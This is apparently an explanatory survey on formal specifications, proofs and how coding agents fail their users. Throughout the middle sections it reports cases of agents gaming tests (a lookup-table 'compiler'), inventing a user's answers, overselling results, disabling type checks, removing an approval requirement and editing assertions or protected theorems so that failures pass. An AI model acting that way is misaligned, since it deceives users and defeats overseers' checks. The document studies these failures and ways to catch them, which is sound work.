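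In one task, the program must split a range of whole numbers into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair are coprime, meaning they share no factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that at least one number in each pair be odd. Every coprime pair meets this condition, but so do 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. For the range from 3 to 6, the specification therefore accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6).

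Another task gives a list of sticks and asks for four that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required a rectangle made from the given sticks but left out the condition that P²/S be the smallest possible. For one list, the specification accepted both a 1 by 1 square, whose P²/S is 16, and a 9 by 15 rectangle, whose P²/S is about 17.1. The model had written a formula for comparing two values of P²/S but never used it.

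Both specifications look sensible, and every correct program would meet them. A deliberately wrong program, such as one that returns the first rectangle it finds, would quickly expose either fault.

Some specifications were too strict. For a task about counting the grid points covered by a set of circles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that computed the answer itself by collecting, sorting and merging intervals. The calculation had a mistake, so the specification rejected the correct answer, 13, for a circle of radius 2 with a smaller circle inside it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a much simpler specification that described the covered points column by column, and it passed every test. A specification that works like a program can have the same kinds of bugs and is just as hard for a person to check.

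A lack of programming skill doesn't explain most of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks where GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and where each input had only one correct output, so that tests could judge a program fairly. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also inconsistent. In three attempts at all 581 tasks, it scored between 56 and 58 per cent each time, but succeeded on a different set of tasks each time. At least one attempt succeeded on 75.6 per cent of the tasks, but all three succeeded on only 34.8 per cent. Sampling several specifications might therefore help, if there were a way to pick out the good one. The model was a mediocre judge of its own specifications, approving 49 of the 191 that had compiled but failed a test.

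### Specifications copied from faulty code

A model can read an existing program and write a specification of what it does. Proving that the code meets such a specification is comparatively easy, because the specification follows the structure of the code. But the proof can't show that the code is right.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for the number of cells in a rhombus of size n. A correct C program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. GPT-5.5 saw only the program and wrote a postcondition requiring the result to equal that formula, which the verifier accepted. If the programmer had mistakenly typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, the program would return 2n(n + 1) + 1. A specification based on that program would require the same incorrect formula, and the verifier would accept it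 too. For n = 2, the program would return 13 instead of 5.

If the postcondition y = f(x) is derived from the program f itself, the verifier only has to prove that f(x) = f(x), which is true of every program, correct or not. The specification may still be useful later, because checking new versions of the code against it will reveal accidental changes. But information about what the user wanted has to come from somewhere other than the code.

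An obvious remedy is to give the model the English requirement along with the code. The researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro on 903 faulty C programs submitted to programming contests. They asked each model for a specification that would check the program against the requirement, without mentioning that the program was wrong. Since every program was faulty, a faithful specification should have made verification fail.

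| Outcome for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the requirement, and verification failed | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Followed the fault, and verification succeeded | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Too weak to reveal the fault, and verification succeeded | 6 | 35 | 33 |

The remaining specifications didn't compile, misstated the requirement in some other way, or couldn't be classified. Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

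Specifications that reproduced the program's fault were rare, but each one gave a wrong program a valid proof. They also outnumbered the specifications that were only too weak. This matters because a search for mutants can't expose a faulty specification that is also strong, such as the one that requires 2n(n + 1) + 1.

A failed verification, on the other hand, is weak evidence that the program is faulty. Of the 694 specifications GPT-5.5 wrote that compiled but failed verification, only 235 counted as faithful. When the model had the requirement and a correct program, verification succeeded only 25.2 per cent of the time. A user who treated every failed proof as a sign of a bug would reject most correct programs.

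The real share of faithful specifications may be somewhat higher than a quarter. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. They classified the specifications automatically by running up to 40 tests on each, and the resulting classifications agreed only moderately with human judgement. They could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, often because these were too complex.

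In another setup, the models worked out the expected conditions from the requirement alone, before using the code, and then revised the result with feedback from the verifier. This raised the share of faithful specifications across the three models from 25.0 to 29.5 per cent. For GPT-5.5, however, the number of faithful specifications peaked after the first revision and then fell to 251, slightly below the 256 it reached without revisions. When verification fails, either the code or the specification may be wrong. If the code is wrong and the model keeps revising the specification, the specification will end up matching the faulty code.

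The models could often detect the fault when asked directly. Wang and colleagues compared their approach with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons through a program in plain language and then decides whether it meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt approved 87.5 per cent of the correct ones and 6.4 per cent of the faulty ones. HoarePrompt's judgement comes without a proof, but at present it is a much better guide than their approach to whether a program meets the requirement.

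An older experiment by Endres and colleagues used simpler conditions. They had models write postconditions from English descriptions, and these caught 64 of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. The postconditions were runtime assertions, so nobody had to prove them, and one could be useful even if it covered only part of a function's behaviour.

### Writing the code and proving it

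The last two abilities have improved the most. On CLEVER, the best result for completing every step rose from one problem in 2025 to 59, which Claude reached with the help of the run that listed readings. GPT-5.4 completed 56 problems and Kimi K2.5 35. This comparison slightly overstates the models' improvement, because the new ones also had better tools and an hour per attempt (four hours for Kimi) instead of ten minutes.

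Even the figure of 59 out of 161 understates what the agents can do, because half the references were faulty. On the 78 feasible problems with a sound reference, GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct 72 times, Claude 70 times and Kimi 53 times. When Claude worked to its own specification and that specification was valid, it succeeded on 151 of 157 feasible problems. A typical proof attempt took Claude about seven minutes and cost about a dollar.

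For at least one of the problems, proving the program correct would in effect have required the agent to prove the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.

The programs were rarely at fault. In three rounds of proofs, Claude attributed a problem to its own code only seven times. In one case, its program stopped searching for the root of an equation after 200 steps, although the specification covered inputs of any size. Ordinary tests might well have missed this error.

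An agent that is good at proofs will often satisfy a bad specification too. Claude wrote and proved programs for 34 of the 81 entries whose reference or helper code was flawed. It succeeded more often when the flaw made the specification weaker, in 13 of 17 cases compared with 21 of the other 64. Sosso and colleagues found that trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the faulty references. Comparing two specifications of the same task revealed far more.

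That suggests a check that doesn't need a trusted reference. Two agents could each write a specification from the same request and try to prove the two equivalent. If the proof fails, either one specification is wrong or the request has two readings, and someone should look at the request and both specifications. The check would miss any misreading that both agents share, which is a serious limit given how often models make the same mistakes. In the audit, three specifications matched a faulty reference by reproducing its fault.

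A proof also counts only if it proves the right statement. In early runs, Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file that it wasn't allowed to change, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. The researchers then added an automatic check that restored the original text.

### From single functions to large systems

Nearly all the evidence about specifications and proofs comes from single functions or short contest programs, and even on these the results get worse as the problems get harder. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a faithful specification for 90 per cent of the easiest problems and 50 per cent of the hardest. In the study of C programs, GPT-5.5, shown only a correct program, wrote a specification that the verifier could prove for 69 per cent of programs without branches but only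 14 per cent of those with nested loops.

Proofs follow the same pattern. In an earlier experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, Sosso and colleagues gave several systems finished programs and specifications from Verina and asked them to write only the proofs. The best system proved 102 of the 106 basic problems and 57 of the 77 advanced ones, not counting faulty entries.

On small functions, the best models are strong at writing code and proving it correct. They usually write valid specifications for simple tasks but are unreliable on harder ones, and they are poor at listing every way a request could be interpreted. In tests on real codebases, most models were poor at telling a vague issue from a complete one, even when their instructions encouraged them to ask questions.

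None of these studies tested whether a model can list the possible interpretations of a requested change to a large system, or write a faithful specification for such a system. Some other benchmarks take their proofs from existing verification projects, but they give the model the specification. A specification for a large system also has to cover cases that don't arise in a single function, such as repeated requests, which IronFleet's specification failed to cover. Success on HumanEval exercises is weak evidence that a model would include such cases.

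Coding agents work on large systems every day, mostly without formal specifications. Their users rely on tests to decide whether the work is done, but an agent can pass the tests without doing what the user asked.

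## How do coding agents meet the checks without doing what was asked?

A coding agent can pass its tests and still give the user the wrong program. It may fill a gap in the request in a way the user would reject, satisfy a check without doing the task, or misreport what it did.

Claude's C Compiler is an example of a badly filled gap in a specification. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines of code, which turn C programs into something a computer can run, under human supervision. The project relied on an established suite of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passes all of them. But the suite checks only how the compiler handles valid programs, not what it should do with invalid ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested the compiler on programs with mistakes, such as a call that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. It compiled many of these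 without an error message, which nobody who wanted a C compiler would accept.

Zhao and colleagues also had agents write C compilers from scratch. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex built a lookup table instead of a compiler. It put the test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the saved answer. It passed 97 per cent of the tests visible to the agent and none of the hidden tests.

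The research organisation Transluce describes a case of misreporting in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. A user had started a planning session in which the agent was supposed to interview them and record their decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned empty answers to all 16 questions. The agent made up the answers, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

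### What a better specification can fix

A better specification would have prevented only the first of these three failures. If the test suite for Claude's C Compiler had included invalid programs and required an error message for each, the gap would have been closed before anyone used the compiler.

The lookup table is different because the task description already clearly asked for a compiler. Adding visible tests would only have made the table longer. Without a proof, someone can only catch the lookup table by reading the code or testing it on programs the agent hasn't seen.

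The invented answers are a fault in the agent's report, not in the program, and no precondition or postcondition can make an agent describe its own work honestly. To catch them, the user has to compare the agent's summary with a record that the agent can't write, such as the question tool's own log. Such misreporting is especially bad for specification elicitation because the agent can record its own guesses as what the user wants.

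### Tests the agent can see, and tests it can't

The 30 tasks in SpecBench range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a description and a set of visible tests, most of which test one feature at a time. Zhao and colleagues withhold a second set of tests that combine the same features. In the database task, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The description tells the agent that people will combine the features, and the reference solution passes both sets.

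The researchers then compute

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

One agent wrote a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join.

Across about 2,000 runs with agents such as Codex and Claude Code, most programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely and tended to be larger on longer tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some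 short tasks have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones split neatly into independent parts.

The researchers read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Most failures came from features that didn't work together, as in the database, or from edge cases.

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but gets the difficult parts wrong will also have a gap, and so would a human programmer. The measure can also miss bad programs. A compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero. But the gap measures how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality, which a user who has only those tests needs to know whatever the agent intended.

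Selecting programs by their visible test scores can make the problem worse. Earlier in the run that produced the lookup table, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever program scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

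Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by adding visible tests that combine features, with mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth 9 points. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. They argue that the extra tests help an agent that could have made the features work together but had no reason to, but not one that finds the combination too hard.

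### Illegitimate successes, and patches that maintainers would refuse

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found outright cheating to be much more common on the hardest tasks in its test suite. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found cheating in at least 16 per cent of the runs that looked successful on tasks that take people more than eight hours. The finding comes from the work behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. If automatic scoring credited an agent with half of these long tasks, and 16 per cent of those successes were fake, its real success rate would be 42 per cent. It could be lower still, because reviewers can count only the cheating they notice.

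A patch can also pass its tests without cheating and still be something nobody wants. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

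The maintainers would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68 per cent. Scaled against that baseline, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

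Some of the refused patches didn't solve the problem in the issue or broke other code, so the tests were too permissive. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's standards. An issue rarely states such standards, so the agent made its own choices, which the maintainers rejected. A better specification could prevent many of these refusals, and METR thinks better prompting would too. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch.

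The review was also unusual because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks and because METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

### Reports that overstate the work

Users who don't read the code rely heavily on the agent's summary of what it did. Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff. It looked for "overselling", where the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. It also looked for "monitor evasion", where the agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work without permission. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives these rates:

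| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions (%) | Severe, SWE-chat (%) | Transluce's own sessions (%) | Severe, Transluce's own (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant, as with the 16 invented answers, or if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using rules that Transluce's researchers had drafted with another Claude model. The researchers tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had flagged as severe, and compared its verdicts with human labels on a small set of sessions. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe finding and decide whether it should stand. The severe rates are therefore better supported than the 34.7 per cent, which depends mostly on a single model's judgement.

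The 34.7 per cent also includes some very minor cases. In one, the agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it had never seen the page. It had good reason to think the link was there, and the user could check at a glance. A false claim also counts even if the agent corrects it a few messages later. But the judge had trouble spotting what an agent had left out, such as a required review that it never started, so the study probably misses some misleading reports.

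Neither figure works as a general rate, because they differ sixfold and the two sets of sessions had different users, tasks and mixes of models. Individual users can also have a large effect. One person accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that person had written explicit review rules for the agent. When a user sets no rules about review, the agent has none to evade, so careful users may appear to have the worst agents.

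### Changing the check instead of the program

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes cases of monitor evasion in which agents switched a check off. One agent silenced a type checker's errors instead of fixing them. It wrote a loop that added a line to the top of every test file in two folders, telling the checker to ignore that file. Another agent needed a reviewer's approval to add its changes to a project's main version. It removed the requirement, added the changes and then put the requirement back.

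Models do the same when the check is a proof. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open models C programs containing assertions that a verifier had to prove. The models had to add the extra conditions that the verifier needs, such as what stays true on each pass through a loop. Since each model returned the whole file, it could also change the program or the assertions, and the verifier would check the changed version.

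The researchers compared each returned file with the original and counted it as unfaithful if the code had changed or an assertion was missing. Every model returned some unfaithful files. On the benchmark's 360 newer programs, the rates ranged from 18 to 73 per cent. Both extremes came from Qwen3-32B, one with extended reasoning on and the other with it off. Excluding the unfaithful files lowered the models' success rates by about a fifth. On the older programs, for example, the first-attempt success rate of models with extended reasoning fell from 38.1 to 30.8 per cent.

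Many of the changes were harmless, such as replacing a variable that held a fixed number with a named constant. Even an altered assertion may be less serious than it looks. In one program, the verifier had to prove that every element of an array was 0. The model changed the assertion to `a[i] == (i >> 16 > 250 ? 1 : 0)`, which requires a 1 instead of a 0 from about position 16.4 million onward. The array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so the two assertions are equivalent for this program, though Xu and colleagues present the change as cheating. The model still changed the assertion without permission, and if someone later made the array much longer, the verifier could accept code that put 1s in it.

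This is easy to prevent once someone thinks of it. A tool can compare the assertions with the originals or, as Sosso and colleagues did, restore the originals before running the proof.

If the model also writes the specification, there is no original specification to restore. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of models that write specifications in Dafny, found that weak specifications were common but trivial ones, which require nothing, were rare. A filter that rejects only trivial specifications would therefore miss most of the weak ones. It would have let through `result >= 0`, the specification for the ladder program, because it excludes negative answers.

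### Newer models and harder tasks

On a fixed set of tasks, newer and stronger models tend to do better. In SpecBench, models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the model cheated somewhat less often than earlier Opus models when given an impossible problem. However, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

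Test scores can also improve faster than the work does. In METR's study of maintainers, the models' success rate rose about 10 percentage points a year faster when judged by tests than when judged by maintainers. This is weak evidence, because the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level and mostly disappeared when METR looked only at the best model of each period.

Harder tasks have the opposite effect. The worst gaps in SpecBench grew with the length of the task, and METR found the most cheating on its hardest tasks. Experience outside benchmarks fits this pattern. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which inspired the Transluce study, Ryan Greenblatt describes overselling by the agents he uses. He says he probably makes this more common by often giving agents very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check and letting them run for a long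 time unsupervised.

People give better models harder work, so a falling failure rate on a benchmark doesn't mean users will see fewer failures. The best evidence on the net effect comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 real sessions. The overall rate of problems fell over time, but a growing share of the remaining problems involved agents breaking the user's explicit constraints or reporting inaccurately on their own work. The study counted a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. Some of the decline could therefore come from developers checking less as they trusted their agents more, which would make them especially likely to miss inaccurate reports.

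### Learning from a wrong program

Each program that passes the tests without doing the task shows something the tests fail to rule out. The lookup table proves that a program can pass 97 per cent of the visible tests without being able to compile anything new, just as returning 0 for every ladder proved that a contract was too permissive. Silva and colleagues look for such programs on purpose and know when they have found one, whereas a coding agent comes across them while trying to pass the tests and delivers them as finished work. If nobody notices, the user has reason to trust a bad program because it passed the tests.

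Hidden tests exposed the lookup table in SpecBench, and a development team can do the same by keeping some of its own tests from the agent. The team can then use what it finds to improve the specification. For example, any invalid program that GCC rejects and Claude's C Compiler accepts is a distinguishing input, and a developer can turn it into a new test. This would help much less with the lookup table. Any C program outside the table would expose it, but the agent could add that program to the table after seeing it, so the team would need to keep writing new hidden tests.

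If a contract covered every possible C program, an agent would have no finite list of cases to memorise. The lookup table would fail verification, provided the contract was correct and the agent hadn't changed it.

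## What is left to check when the code has been proved correct?

lean-zip is a library for compressing and decompressing files that AI agents wrote and then proved correct. They worked in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the project in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C library, into Lean with little human guidance.

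The main theorem is about a compressor C and a decompressor D. For every input x smaller than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) and every compression level l,

D(C(x, l)) = x.

In words, if you compress any data below the size limit and then decompress the result, you get the original back.

Suppose an agent received only that sentence and had to write both functions. It could write a compressor and a decompressor that each return their input unchanged. The theorem would hold, but no file would get smaller.

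The author could also require the output to follow DEFLATE, the format zlib uses, so that other programs can read it. This rules out copying the input unchanged, because most files aren't valid DEFLATE data. But DEFLATE allows blocks of uncompressed data, and lean-zip's proof has a separate case for them. A compressor that used only such blocks would meet both requirements and make every file slightly longer.

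The specification therefore also needs a requirement about size. A workable one might be that the output is never longer than what a simple reference compressor produces. The specification can't require every output to be shorter than its input, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. Two inputs would have to share an output, and no decompressor could recover both.

lean-zip's theorem leaves less open than this, because it is about two particular functions whose code is fixed. But the theorem doesn't show that they make files smaller or follow the format. For that, users rely on zlib's existing test suite, which lean-zip passes, and on further theorems about parts of the program.

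### A search for bugs in lean-zip

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, and published the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including those for decompression and reading ZIP archives. It also used standard tools to detect memory errors and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

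In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside the proof.

One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that size without checking it. A 156-byte file could record a size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The usual unzip program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file. Nobody had written a specification for this part of lean-zip, so no proof covered it.

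The other was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. This bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. To reserve space for an array, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request was close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wrapped round to about 23, and the runtime reserved only that many bytes for a far larger array. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the bug.

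The theorem probably explains little of the verified code's clean result. It doesn't cover memory errors, and Lean prevents most of them in any program, for example by requiring a proof or a run-time check that an array position exists. Even the unverified archive code had no memory errors of its own. C offers no such protection, and the home page of zlib, the C version, lists several recently fixed memory errors, one of which allowed writes up to 8 MB past the end of a buffer.

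The theorem's advantage over tests is in showing that the output is right. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) points out that a fault affecting one input in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of escaping 1,000 random tests. By the same formula, a fault affecting one input in a billion would have the same chance of escaping 106 million. Fuzzers do better than random tests because they steer towards inputs that reach new code, but only the proof covers every input.

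### The theorem and its assumptions

A proved theorem can still be the wrong one. Adam Langley gives a good example in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). He wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. It relies on a table of states, each of which holds a symbol and the information needed to find the next state. Language models proved the following theorem in about 20 minutes. If the table-building function returns a table, then:

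- the table has the right size;
- each symbol has the right number of states;
- every step leads to a valid state;
- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

A function that never returned a table would also satisfy the theorem. So would one that swapped the contents of two states, although the decompressor would then misread files from other programs. Langley also tests the function against three sample tables from the format's standard, which should expose either fault.

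Wrong statements are common. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) cites a researcher who found many while translating the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems into Lean. In the paper's simplest example, a model translates "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number. Lean assumes whole numbers and rounds down, so the model can end up proving that 3/2 = 1. De Moura reports a software case in which a team verifying Rabia, a method for getting several servers to agree, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that had gone unnoticed in two separate tools.

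The assumptions need the same attention. lean-zip's guarantee originally stopped at 1 GiB, so it didn't cover a 2 GiB backup. De Moura calls the limit a by-product of how the AI built the proof. But *Why Lean?* (2026), a review of Lean projects, calls it a deliberate guard against zip bombs, small files that expand enormously. A later version of the theorem, shown on the Lean website, lets the caller choose the limit.

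An assumption can also make a theorem worthless. If a theorem assumes its own conclusion, the proof is trivial, but the proof assistant's kernel still accepts it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports using an automatic check to guard against this in machine-written proofs. The check compares each theorem's assumptions with its conclusion and blocks the change if they look too similar. Other researchers have had to guard against a related problem, in which models alter the assertions they are meant to prove.

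### Properties nobody stated

Langley's decompressor is about ten times slower than the standard one. His theorem allows this because it sets no limit on running time. lean-zip's archive bug arose in the same way, because nobody had stated a limit on memory. IronFleet was also missing a requirement about repeated requests.

A specification can also leave out secrecy, as in the refinement paradox. De Moura imagines an AI rewriting a library for encrypted connections. The new code passes every test, but its execution path depends on the secret key, so an attacker who times it can learn something about the key. Requiring a proof that the running time doesn't depend on the key would catch this. But someone would have to think to ask for that proof, and the formal model would have to include timing as well as inputs and outputs.

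### The program that actually runs

A proof is about a mathematical model of a program, which can differ from what the computer does. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into them. The mathematics treats the noise as a real number of unlimited precision, but computers usually round to floating-point numbers. The Lean website cites an attack by Mironov that used this difference to break the privacy guarantee. SampCert, a Lean project in use at Amazon Web Services, avoids the problem by generating whole-number noise, and contains more than 12,000 lines of proof.

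A proof can also miss bugs in whole-number arithmetic. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a bug that survived for nearly a decade in Java's standard binary search. The code found the middle of a range by computing (lo + hi) / 2, and on very large arrays the sum was too big for the integer type. They present this as a bug that a specification catches and tests miss, which is true only if the proof uses the computer's limited integers. With the unlimited integers of ordinary mathematics, the sum always fits, so the proof would succeed despite the bug.

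The theorem about lean-zip is about its Lean code, but the computer runs machine code that a compiler produced from it. Like the kernel, the runtime and the hardware, the compiler therefore belongs to the trusted base, which is everything a proof assumes to be correct. The buffer overflow was a failure of this trusted base.

Developers can reduce the amount of software that must be trusted. In *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*, Carlsson and Rönning (2022) aimed to produce verified machine code for a compressor by using CakeML, a compiler that has its own proof of correctness. SampCert doesn't need Lean's compiler, but its users must trust a custom translation tool instead. Langley tried to prove that fast, hand-optimised machine code matched functions written in Lean, but he and several language models got this to work only for tiny functions.

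### Who checks the proof checker?

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported a flaw in Lean itself that let a false theorem pass as checked.

One remedy is an independent proof checker. Lean exports the finished proof to a file, and a separate program, often written by different people in a different language, checks every step again. A false proof passes only if both programs have a fault that lets it through. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents one such checker, ordinary testing is poor at finding these faults because they tend to be where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. When the paper was published as *Lean4Lean* (2026), the checker could verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official one.

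Many people have since written their own proof checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests them, had five separate checkers in February 2026, according to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026). By late November, the site listed 36, though some were variants of the same program. The official checker rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set, but nine others each accepted at least one. A second checker is therefore useful alongside the official one but not in place of it. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs, can run two checkers on the same proof.

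Independent checkers mainly protect against faults in the kernel, and the September flaw was elsewhere. If a proof assumes that the compiler did a calculation correctly, a second checker may have to accept the same assumption. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, so a reader can spot such proofs and reject them. A rule against them isn't enough. *Why Lean?* describes a project that forbids such proofs but still had them in 27 files.

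### Does a proof leave people less to read?

Langley argues that once the statement being proved is right, only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. He allows two exceptions, since people may have to repair a proof when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can use up the checker's memory. If he is right, a reviewer can read a short statement instead of a long program.

Some proofs are too long for anyone to sensibly read line by line. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes one with 1,945,081 lines of Lean. Its authors instead took responsibility for the definitions, the assumptions and the theorem. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes much the same approach to Lean code written with help from Claude Code.

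For ordinary programs, de Moura suggests using a simple, slow version as the specification, as in program sketching. An AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always agree.

The traditional obstacle to proving code correct was the labour involved. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the code. AI has greatly reduced that labour, but models still often fail to find a proof. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for 189 tasks from Verina and gave it up to 50 attempts to prove each one correct. It succeeded for 15 per cent. Another 60 per cent passed the tests, but the model could neither prove nor disprove that they were correct. In experiments by Sosso and colleagues, agents with better tools did far better on Verina's proofs.

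Sceptics, including some who work on verification, have other objections. A mistake in one definition can make a theorem trivial, for instance if the definition implicitly assumes that the program always finishes. When code is complicated, a model may write a simpler version and prove that correct instead, although the bugs were in the complicated parts. The theorem's statement also gets longer as it covers more of the real system, such as the compiler or the chip, until reviewing it is as hard as reviewing code. And a model rewarded for finished proofs may learn to exploit flaws in the proof assistant.

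Lean's defenders reply that developers can write the program in Lean from the start, which avoids errors in translating it into the proof assistant, and that the compiler is a risk in any language. The sceptics doubt that most programmers will give up Python and TypeScript. As for cheating, the defenders think that Lean's weaknesses reflect a lack of effort so far, not a basic obstacle, and that work on them has begun with tools such as Comparator. People can also write the main theorem themselves, so that any mistakes in it are accidental. These are good answers to the worry about cheating, but they don't show that the statement will stay short.

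lean-zip offers a way to test that. Its main theorem takes about five lines, while *Why Lean?* counts 20,606 lines of specifications and proofs in 42 files. For comparison, the main file of zlib's C compressor has 2,188 lines. Someone who cares only about getting their data back can read five lines instead of thousands.

The saving is much smaller if the specification also has to cover the DEFLATE format. A readable decompressor can define the format, and Nayuki's *Simple DEFLATE decompressor* takes just under 1,000 lines, a little less than half the length of zlib's main compressor file, though zlib has other files too. Someone would also have to compare the definition with the published standard. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal version of the standard and found the original hard to read and confusing in places.

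Yanahama and Sannai measured more systematically how much less a person has to review. Their tool starts from a theorem and collects every definition that could affect its meaning, leaving out whatever only the proof uses. It treats Mathlib and Lean's standard library as correct. For one theorem about Brownian motion, a person would have to review 14 of 227 items. In three projects made up mostly of mathematical proofs, the tool removed 94 to 99 per cent of the items on average. In a project on the security of digital signatures, it removed only 27 per cent, because most of the definitions described computations that the theorems were about.

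*Why Lean?* cites this work for a 20- to 100-fold improvement in review efficiency. That fits the mathematical projects, but the same calculation gives about 1.4-fold for the signature project. Neither figure measures reading time, since some definitions take much longer to understand than others. Most software is probably closer to the signature project, because a theorem about a program usually depends on definitions of what the program computes.

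The saving can grow over time, though. If an agent rewrites lean-zip's compressor to make it faster, the theorem can stay the same. Lean has to check a new proof, but nobody has to reread the five lines.

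## What must people check in code written by a model, and how well do they do it?

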